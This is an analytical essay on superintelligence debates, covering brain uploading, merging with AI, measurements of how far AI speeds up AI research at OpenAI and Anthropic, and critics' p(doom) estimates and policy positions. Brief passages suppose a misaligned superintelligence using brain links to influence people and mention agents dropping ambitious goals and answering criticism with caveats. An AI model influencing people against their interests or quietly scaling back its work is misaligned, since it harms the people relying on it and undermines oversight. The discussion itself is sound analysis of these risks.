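Uploading requires a map of the brain and a way to make it run. Researchers published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

In the same year, a team from Harvard and Google published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, based on 1.4 million gigabytes of images. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so imaging it at that resolution would produce more than a trillion gigabytes. That scale does not make a complete map impossible, and faster microscopes and better software will make one cheaper. AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons through the images.

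A map of the brain's connections may not be enough to emulate it. The worm's wiring diagram did not show how strong each connection was, or whether it excited or inhibited the next neuron, and decades later researchers still could not reproduce the worm's full behaviour from it. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argued in 2022 that people overrate emulation because it seems to combine two respectable ideas, that the mind is a kind of computation and that scientists can map the brain's connections. He concluded that it is no more promising than other speculative routes to superintelligence, and he was equally doubtful that it would make anyone immortal. Some neuroscientists suspect that neurons store part of what they learn in molecules inside the cell. If they are right, even a perfect map of the connections would leave out some of the person's memories.

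Some forecasts avoid this problem by considering only computing power. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* suggests that brain emulation may be possible around 2040. It counts the brain's proteins and similar molecules, at least 10⁷ in each of 10¹¹ cells, and estimates how many operations each performs per second. This may indicate when a computer will be fast enough, but not when anyone will know what it should calculate, which is the part Mandelbaum doubts.

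Adam Becker rejects uploading more completely, and thinks its supporters take the comparison between brains and computers too literally. This is a fair criticism of anyone who talks about the mind as a file that can be copied. But the brain does not have to be a computer for a simulation of it to work, since engineers also simulate aircraft and storms. Hanson has doubts about enhancement, but he expects emulated brains within about a century and has written a book about the economy they would create.

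### Ten bits a second

Musk assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), argues that they do not. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's output is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

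To check whether the fingers are the bottleneck, the two researchers looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, players study a scrambled cube and then solve it without seeing it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second, without having to move their hands quickly. Professional players of the video game StarCraft manage about 10. The highest rates were for reading, at 28 to 45 bits a second, and recognising objects, at 30 to 50. The light-sensitive cells in one eye can send more than a billion bits a second. The brain discards nearly all of this, and nobody fully understands why it keeps so little.

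At 10 bits a second, a person processes 576,000 bits in a 16-hour day. That is 72 kilobytes, less than an ordinary phone photo. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about the same rate, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

The same calculation puts the typing implants in perspective:

| | Words a minute | Bits a second |
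|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, best typing speed | 40 | 3.3 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for its speech implant | 140 | 11.7 |
| Speaker giving a talk | 160 | 13.3 |

The goal of 140 words comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That speed would be wonderful for somebody who cannot speak, but it is no faster than conversation.

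Even the implant company Paradromics has published an article on its website, Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, agreeing that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits a second. The estimate is incomplete because it counts only choices that matter to a task. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called it "airtight" for conscious tasks but said unconscious ones such as walking might show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

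Musk could also answer that nobody has measured thought directly. All the figures come from behaviour, which might not reveal a faster stream of ideas. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that this is an open question but gives reasons to doubt that such a stream is thousands of times faster. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold as they evolved, while their rhythms stayed much the same, perhaps because brains have to keep time with muscles. An interface might also detect words that a person has considered and rejected. Someone would still have to decide which words to say, which takes time however many electrodes there are. Jiang also doubts that anyone could download a skill such as playing the piano, because it depends on the player's own hands, hearing and practised corrections.

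In a merged system, the human part would probably be the bottleneck. Suppose the AI writes a 30,000-word analysis in one minute and the human half must approve it. At 250 words a minute, reading it takes two hours. The person could ask for a summary, or set a goal and leave the rest to the machine, but people already work with AI agents this way without implants.

The limit does not apply to uploads. If an emulated brain ran a thousand times faster than a biological one, it would presumably handle 10,000 bits a second. People who want to keep up with machines therefore have a reason to upload themselves, which makes it urgent to know whether they would survive the process.

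### Whether the person would survive

An upload might not be conscious, which would make uploading a form of death even if the copy behaved perfectly. Chalmers argues against this objection by imagining that a person's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial ones that do exactly what the originals did. The person would behave exactly as before. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to either vanish suddenly or fade. A sudden end would mean that one neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none. Fading would mean that a person with almost no experience left still sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would last through the whole replacement.

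The argument assumes that artificial neurons can be perfect substitutes. The patient's reports can't serve as evidence, because the replacements guarantee the same behaviour whether or not consciousness has faded. The argument relies instead on how implausible it is that people could be so wrong about their own experience, which is a good reason to accept it but not proof.

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the one who was scanned. Identical twins can have very similar minds, but if one dies, the other's survival does not save them. Chalmers imagines a scanner that copies Dave without harming him, so that the original, BioDave, lives alongside the upload, DigiDave. BioDave keeps his house and his friends, and it seems natural to say that he is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave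 could turn the copy into Dave.

Gradual replacement suggests the opposite answer. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts every month for 100 months. No single month seems to kill him, so the person at the end should still be Dave. If so, the same process should work in a day, then in a minute, and then all at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers cannot decide between the two arguments. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but would hesitate before letting anybody destroy his brain to copy it.

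The philosopher Susan Schneider raises objections to merging in *Artificial You* (2019). She points out that people who hope to merge usually think of a person as a pattern of information, like a program. But two computers could run the same pattern at once, and one person cannot be two people. She suggests that to remain the same person, someone must also continue through space and time without a break, which an upload does not do. Enhancement creates a second problem. If the pattern is what makes someone who they are, changing it drastically, even through a series of gradual upgrades, could end that person while the brain stays in place.

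Schneider's first point is a strong objection to uploading by scanning, but gradual replacement keeps the continuity she asks for. Her second point exposes a gap in Chalmers's main argument, which covers only replacements that work exactly like the originals. Merging is supposed to make people much more intelligent, so the replacements would have to work differently. He answers that a person could survive enhancement too if each stage were reasonably continuous with the last. Growing up supports this answer, since a three-year-old becomes an adult with a vastly different mind and we still call them the same person. It is less clear that this would hold for a much larger change.

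Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who opposes radical enhancement, thinks people can decide without solving these puzzles. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because the possible reward is so great. In Agar's version, the bet is on whether Searle was right that running a program does not produce a mind.

| | Uploads have minds | Uploads have no minds |
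|---|---|---|
| Upload | A longer and more capable life | Death |
| Keep the brain | A good human life | A good human life |

Agar thinks it is irrational to risk death for the extra benefits of uploading, since a person who keeps their brain does well either way. He adds that a society able to upload people would probably also have medicine to keep their bodies healthy for a very long time.

The philosopher Neil Levy replied in 2011 that nearly everything people do carries some risk of death, so a rule against taking any such risk would forbid crossing the road. The size of the risk matters. If p is the chance that uploading kills, U the value of an uploaded life and L the value of the life a person would give up, uploading is worthwhile when

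(1 − p) × U > L

If p is 50%, the uploaded life has to be more than twice as good as the life given up. Uploading would be a reckless gamble for a healthy 30-year-old. For somebody with a week to live, L is so small that even a high p might be acceptable. Agar's wager is therefore good advice for most people, but a weak argument against uploading for those with the most reason to do it.

Early volunteers could do little to reduce the uncertainty, since a mindless copy would also report that everything was fine. Chalmers expects most people to stop worrying once friends and relatives with partly artificial brains seem normal. He is probably right, but their lack of worry would be poor evidence that those friends and relatives were still conscious.

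### Whether the result would be good or fair

Agar has a separate objection that applies even if everyone survives. He accepts moderate enhancement but opposes raising human abilities far beyond anything now possible. In his view, much of what people care about has value for them as humans, and they would lose touch with it if they changed too much. For example, if a woman's mind ran a thousand times faster than her son's, a remark that took him five seconds would seem to her to last almost an hour and a half. She could slow herself down to listen, but each hour with him would take up what would have felt like six weeks at her usual speed.

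In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a test for objections of this kind. Someone who thinks that more intelligence would be bad should say whether less would be good. If both seem bad, that person has to explain why the present level happens to be about right, and may just be attached to what is familiar. Agar's explanation is that human friendships and ambitions developed around human abilities. But this only shows that people would lose something. Merged people might gain friendships and ambitions that suited them as well as ours suit us, and it is hard to compare the two lives from outside.

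Agar's worry about fairness is easier to share. Most people believe that humans matter more than mice, partly because humans have greater mental abilities. Agar warned in 2013 that radically enhanced beings might apply the same reasoning to ordinary humans and feel entitled to sacrifice them for the greater good. They could do this without being cruel, just as scientists can experiment on mice without being cruel.

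People could not easily refuse to merge, either. If enhanced lawyers did a week's work in an hour, a lawyer who declined an implant could find no clients, even with a legal right to remain unenhanced. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, which favours merging, expresses doubt that people can keep their collective grasp on the world without it. If so, those who refuse would lose their say in how the world is run. Altman thinks the process probably cannot be stopped, and such pressure is one reason it might continue even if most people would prefer that nobody merged.

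Those who accept an implant would depend on the company that made it. Zheng and Meister note that the main makers of the older eye implants went out of business and left patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. An implant linked to an AI could also reveal a great deal about its owner. Jiang says it might detect tiredness, emotions, and actions that a person prepares and then cancels. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, but few countries have followed. These problems weigh heavily against a future in which everyone needs an implant to earn a living, though they are not a reason to deny one to someone who cannot speak.

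### Whether merging would prevent people from being surpassed

Altman's argument about conflict works only if every powerful AI merges with humans. If one company connects its AI to human employees and a rival lets its AI run alone, the rival would pull ahead, as in gradual disempowerment, because the first AI has to wait whenever it needs a human decision. A ban on unmerged AI could prevent this, but governments able to enforce such a ban could also forbid superintelligence, which would make merging unnecessary.

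Soon after Altman's essay appeared, the software engineer Alex Hudson pointed out another weakness in the idea of a merge, which is that it assumes the machines will want to take people with them (*We're not in the merge*, 2017). If a superintelligence has goals that conflict with human ones, as the pessimists expect, a connection to millions of brains would give it one more way to influence people.

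Merging would help most if it happened before anyone built a superintelligence by other means. If engineers first emulated and then enhanced human brains, the first superintelligent beings would start with human memories and values. They would be less alien than a machine trained from nothing, but that would not make them safe, since power has corrupted plenty of ordinary humans. Chalmers mentions this order of events as one possibility, but it now looks unlikely. Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain, and Merge Labs is planning on a timescale of decades, while Clark expects an AI to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

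Chalmers proposes an alternative in which the machines come first and then enhance people because their designers taught them to value doing so. A superintelligence might well solve the brain-scanning problems that human engineers cannot. But people would then have to make the machines safe before merging with them, which is the problem that merging was supposed to avoid.

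## How far AI now speeds up AI research

Clark's forecast for 2028 is more plausible if AI already does much of the work of building AI. Until 2026, outsiders could only guess how much it did, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released some internal data. These data bear on the main dispute between sceptics and believers, which is whether using AI to help build AI accelerates progress.

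### What agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their daily work to coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, according to figures in a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

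| Kind of task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% |

These figures are estimates. For an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how long a person would have needed for a task and whether the agent had succeeded. The rise also depends on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. It overstates the improvement if they learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understates it if they moved on to harder ones. According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

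In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses company data to argue against forecasts of an early singularity. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because benchmarks measure a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction leaves a factor of three or four, which supports Naam's claim that tidy tests overstate the models' abilities. His further claim, that the length of real tasks agents can complete is growing much more slowly than forecasters predicted, is less secure because the mix of tasks kept changing.

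### Choosing what to investigate

Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, a skill researchers call taste. Wenbo's *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an Anthropic article claiming that Claude can already match or surpass people at writing code and running experiments, but that taste is still left to humans.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research taste in *TasteVal*, which sets eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Better taste could matter more than faster coding, because a researcher who chooses better experiments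 needs fewer chips. But the test supplied the problems, so it didn't measure whether models can find good ones, which is also part of taste. Models still trail people at judging proposals. In a test built from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for experienced researchers themselves.

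Agents did badly when they had to decide for themselves how to pursue a research question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which a team based mainly at Princeton took the main questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of one of their budgets unspent.

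Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Reviewer bias is a less plausible explanation for the unspent money and the early retreats.

OpenAI's experience is similarly mixed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI at generating ideas for long.

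### Why faster work need not mean faster progress

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own projects, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they used AI. Newer tools probably save time, according to a later progress report by METR (2026), but the same method can no longer show how much. When METR (2026) began a larger trial, many programmers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI. Those who benefit most are probably the most likely to decline, so the trial would understate the benefit.

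Even when AI does save researchers time, they may spend it on less valuable work. A researcher who can test only one idea a week will pick the most promising. With AI agents, the same person might test ten, but the other nine looked less promising from the start. OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 than in any earlier month since it began counting in January 2025. It warned that progress would probably not keep pace with the number of experiments, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI also had far more computing power than in 2025, so the agents don't account for all the extra experiments.

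Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and the other half thinking, and every result needs a fixed amount of each. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time thinking and produce twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore implies that thinking is not a strict bottleneck, unless much of the new code is worth less than the old.

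If code can partly replace other work, a standard economic formula gives the gain in a researcher's output as M^β, where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. As the version published by METR (2026) calculates, this comes to

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful when code takes almost no effort to produce. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. One commenter said that easier coding had let their team test more product ideas, but that the team found good ones about as often as before.

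### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough study so far of whether AI research has sped up. For it, METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the study's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

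METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

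Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions limit outside scrutiny and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

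The estimate also depends on the data used. Lorica's figures range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the estimate is only 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's improvement came from catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's figures show a smaller acceleration. On its internal version of the same index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two periods overlap.

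Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports much higher estimates from Anthropic's employees, who in informal polls put their own speed-up from the latest model at up to 12 times. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

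The study still surprised people who had expected less, such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

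Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This has some support from METR, which found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months but was not confident in that finding. There is good evidence that the pace of research at Anthropic has risen, but one rise does not show that it will keep rising.

### Computing power or researchers' labour

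METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But companies also use computing power to test ideas, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it explains much of the change. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here L is research labour, human or artificial, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Labour alone would have to grow 3.5-fold to double the pace. If both inputs grow together, each needs only to double, and labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below half, and that limits on computing power for research would be an effective way to regulate it.

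He argues from Anthropic's incentives, and there is no full public account of how the company divided its chips. If he is right, it would matter to the singularity thesis, because a speed-up that depends on buying more chips can continue only as fast as factories can make them, whereas the software explosion Forethought describes needs no new chips.

OpenAI's records suggest that chips are scarce. In August, new security rules cut the computing power for one set of experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the decline by using the chips for other models, so they evidently had more experiments waiting than they could run.

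A survey of 101 of the company's research staff suggests something similar. It asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's people and 30% of its computing power. If those losses would be equally harmful, a formula like Greenblatt's fits with exponents of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for computing power, and implies that the agents make research about 1.2 times as fast. This is a rough inference from hypothetical questions, but it is closer to OpenAI's modest acceleration than to the doubling at Anthropic.

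Economists have not settled the matter either. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 and got opposite answers from two economic models. In one, the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips was about 2.6, so labour could easily replace chips. In the other, they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI models, and the elasticity fell to about zero, which would make chips a strict bottleneck.

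### Estimates of r

This dispute changes how large r, the returns parameter, has to be for an explosion. In the growth model, all research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency, A. If AI labour grows with A but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, Greenblatt's exponents change the model's equation to

A′/A ∝ A^(0.55 − 1/r)

Growth then speeds up only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, rather than above 1. Believers can answer that better software also makes experiments cheaper. If experiments became cheaper as fast as AI labour did, the threshold would fall back to 1.

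Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch put it at about 1.4 for software that recognises images and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Davidson adjusted such figures for his simulation of a software explosion, because an explosion would differ from past research in several ways, including a fixed supply of chips. He settled on a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers both an explosion and a near halt in progress, so it gives neither side much reason for confidence.

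### What AI researchers believe

AI researchers were divided about the intelligence explosion long before these data appeared. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published machine learning papers about a version of Good's argument that once machines do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the respondents, 29% called the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct.

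Grace and a larger team repeated the question in 2023, in a survey of 2,778 researchers. About half of those who answered it gave the argument at least an even chance. This result was similar to the earlier one, and the percentages differ mainly because the second includes people who thought the chances were about even. In the summer of 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities, and 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

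These answers show that the explosion is not a fringe idea among specialists. They are weaker evidence that it will happen, because a specialist can know how to train a network without knowing the value of r. All three studies also predate the 2026 measurements, which might have changed many minds.

### How to tell a one-off speed-up from an explosion

A new tool can make research permanently faster without making it keep accelerating. On a graph of AI capability, progress would then follow a straight line, then a steeper one. In an intelligence explosion, the line would keep getting steeper even with no additional chips or staff. Anthropic's data since October 2025 show one steepening, which fits either pattern.

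Epoch AI found strong evidence in three of four measures that AI progress had accelerated since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for models that reason at length before answering. The reasoning models brought a single jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Several steadily steepening curves fitted almost as well. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributed much of the faster pace to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training used a large part of the computing budget.

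To find out whether AI software is speeding up its own improvement, researchers would have to separate the effect of better software from that of more computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines a measure they could use, effective compute, which is how much more computing power developers would have needed to match a new model using the old algorithms. Suppose they would have needed 40 times as much as the old model used, but the new model used only five times as much. Better software then supplied the remaining factor of eight, or three doublings. If successive doublings took less and less time while staff numbers and computing power for experiments stayed the same, researchers would have direct evidence of an intelligence explosion. They could run this test only if companies published those inputs as well as their models' scores.

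OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Mowshowitz discusses the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Reasoning models transformed what AI could do while the score was flat, so perplexity misses at least half of what matters. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, which divide text into units differently.

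Public benchmarks may not help much either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that it is also becoming more difficult to measure these capabilities. Another METR project, listed on METR's website, counts discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms instead of using benchmarks.

A company could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning its newest agents to some research teams and older ones to others for several months, giving every team the same number of people and chips, and comparing the improvements they found. If it repeated this with each generation of agents, a roughly constant advantage over teams without agents would indicate a one-off speed-up. An explosion would require the advantage to grow faster than new improvements became harder to find.

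## Where the critics disagree with one another

Even a perfect experiment on AI research would answer only one of the critics' questions, how fast machines can improve themselves. Critics who agree on the speed can still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, whether it would do harm and what governments should do. The table compares nine critics. A dash means the critic takes no clear stand.

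| Critic | Is superintelligence possible? | Would it come fast? | Would it be bad? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose | Not on a digital computer | – | – | – |
| Pinker | Rejects the idea | No | It would have no drive to dominate | Careful engineering under independent oversight |
| Marcus | Not by enlarging language models | No | Dangerous, but extinction is unlikely | Stronger regulation |
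| Thorstad | – | No | Extinction is unlikely | Give this danger less priority |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doubt that machines would far surpass people who use AI | No, adoption takes decades | Mostly familiar harms | Make society more resilient |
| Bender | Calls the idea marketing | – | – | Deal with present harms |
| Lanier | – | – | – | Credit and pay the people whose work AI uses |
| Joy | Yes | Yes, perhaps from about 2030 | Yes, possibly extinction | Give up the most dangerous research |
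| Yudkowsky | Yes | Probably | Yes, everyone would die | Halt development worldwide |

Some critics who expect no superintelligence give incompatible reasons. Penrose thinks that human understanding is not computation, while Pinker's 1997 book *How the Mind Works* defends the theory that the mind is a kind of computer. Two incompatible arguments can still support the sceptical case better than either does alone, though believers sometimes treat such conflicts as a weakness of the whole case. If each argument has a 10% chance of being right, and they cannot both be right, there is a 20% chance that one of them is.

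### A pointless ban or a dangerous distraction

The conflict between sceptics and pessimists has higher stakes. If machines cannot surpass people, a ban on superintelligence forbids something that will never exist. If they can, dismissing the subject as a distraction may use up the time available to prevent a disaster.

The quarrel became bitter in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the reaction as the start of a conflict over identity between people most concerned about AI's existing effects and people most concerned about its future dangers. The actual positions did not divide so simply. Marcus thought superintelligence was a long way off but signed the letter because unreliable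 systems can also be dangerous. Yudkowsky refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. According to Shapira's *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs*, his article for *Time* that month was titled "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down".

A sceptic can support a ban on attempts to build a superintelligence, or at least a pause. Newport denies that the leading companies can build one, but he thinks their attempts can do harm anyway. If he is right, a law against trying would have a purpose even if nobody could succeed.

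The charge of distraction could also be true even if the danger is real, since the public has limited attention. The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says that warnings of extinction distract from job losses and data centres' environmental damage. Marcus thinks constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about readers, though it does not show how legislators divide their time.

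### What each side wants governments to do

Critics who agree that no singularity is near still recommend different policies. Some want ordinary regulation. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, Kaplan responds to campaigner Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty banning superintelligence. He prefers clear government standards and independent experts who can monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, much as governments have treated aviation and nuclear energy. He fears that a ban would also remove tools for dealing with asteroids, climate change and famine.

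Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of shock without having to predict them. For example, defenders could use AI to find flaws in software before attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would make society more fragile, because a failure at one company would affect everybody. Pessimists want as few people as possible to have such systems. Compromising on the details of regulation would not settle this disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that letting anyone download a powerful model strengthens defenders, while Yudkowsky thinks it makes a halt harder to enforce.

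Bender and Lanier want to change the subject, to the companies' present conduct and to the people whose work trains the models.

Those who want to stop superintelligence or slow AI development disagree about how to do it. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reported that Senator Sanders's draft bill included 20-year prison sentences for anyone who worked on superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November 2026 for a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to slow down together so that safety work can catch up. IT之家 reports that Alexander also wants a slowdown, but by international agreement.

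Kaplan's approval system is closer to these proposals than his tone suggests, since a regulator who can approve a model can also refuse one. They differ mainly on the burden of proof. Ordinary regulation lets a company proceed once it passes known tests, whereas supporters of a halt think nobody yet knows which tests would be good enough.

### Two critics who both say 9%

People often summarise these positions as a "p(doom)", an estimated probability that AI will destroy humanity, and the estimates vary widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two of them. Nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while 89 successful forecasters and other experts in a study gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. Part of the eightyfold gap comes from the different events and dates. The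 philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that the predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

Agreement on a number can be just as uninformative. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recommends examining the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind such estimates. Suppose two imaginary critics, Anna and Ben, both put the chance of disaster from a fast-arriving superintelligence at 9%. They get there by multiplying the chance that superintelligence is possible, the chance that it comes fast if it is possible, and the chance of disaster if it does:

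Anna: 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09

Ben: 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.09

Anna thinks superintelligence is very likely possible and would probably turn out well. Ben thinks it is very likely impossible but would certainly be a disaster if it came fast. The next table shows how each estimate changes if both become certain of one step and leave the others unchanged.

| What they learn | Anna's chance of disaster | Ben's chance of disaster |
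|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 9% | 9% |
| Superintelligence is possible | 10% | 90% |
| If possible, it would come fast | 18% | 10% |
| If it came fast, it would be a disaster | 45% | 9% |

Anna should therefore follow research on whether developers can control their models, while Ben should watch what the models can do. Suppose the mathematical proofs of 2026 raised Anna's estimate that superintelligence is possible from 90% to 95%, and Ben's from 10% to 50%. Anna's estimate of the chance of disaster would rise to 9.5%, and Ben's to 45%. Ben, who had been more sceptical about superintelligence, would now be far more alarmed than Anna, even though neither had reasoned badly.

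They should also want different policies. Anna sees a 36% chance of a fast superintelligence that turns out well (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8), and a permanent ban would eliminate that chance. She might accept that loss if she thought extinction was bad enough. But safety research that halved the chance of disaster at the last step would cut her total risk of disaster to 4.5% and keep the benefits, so she should try that first.

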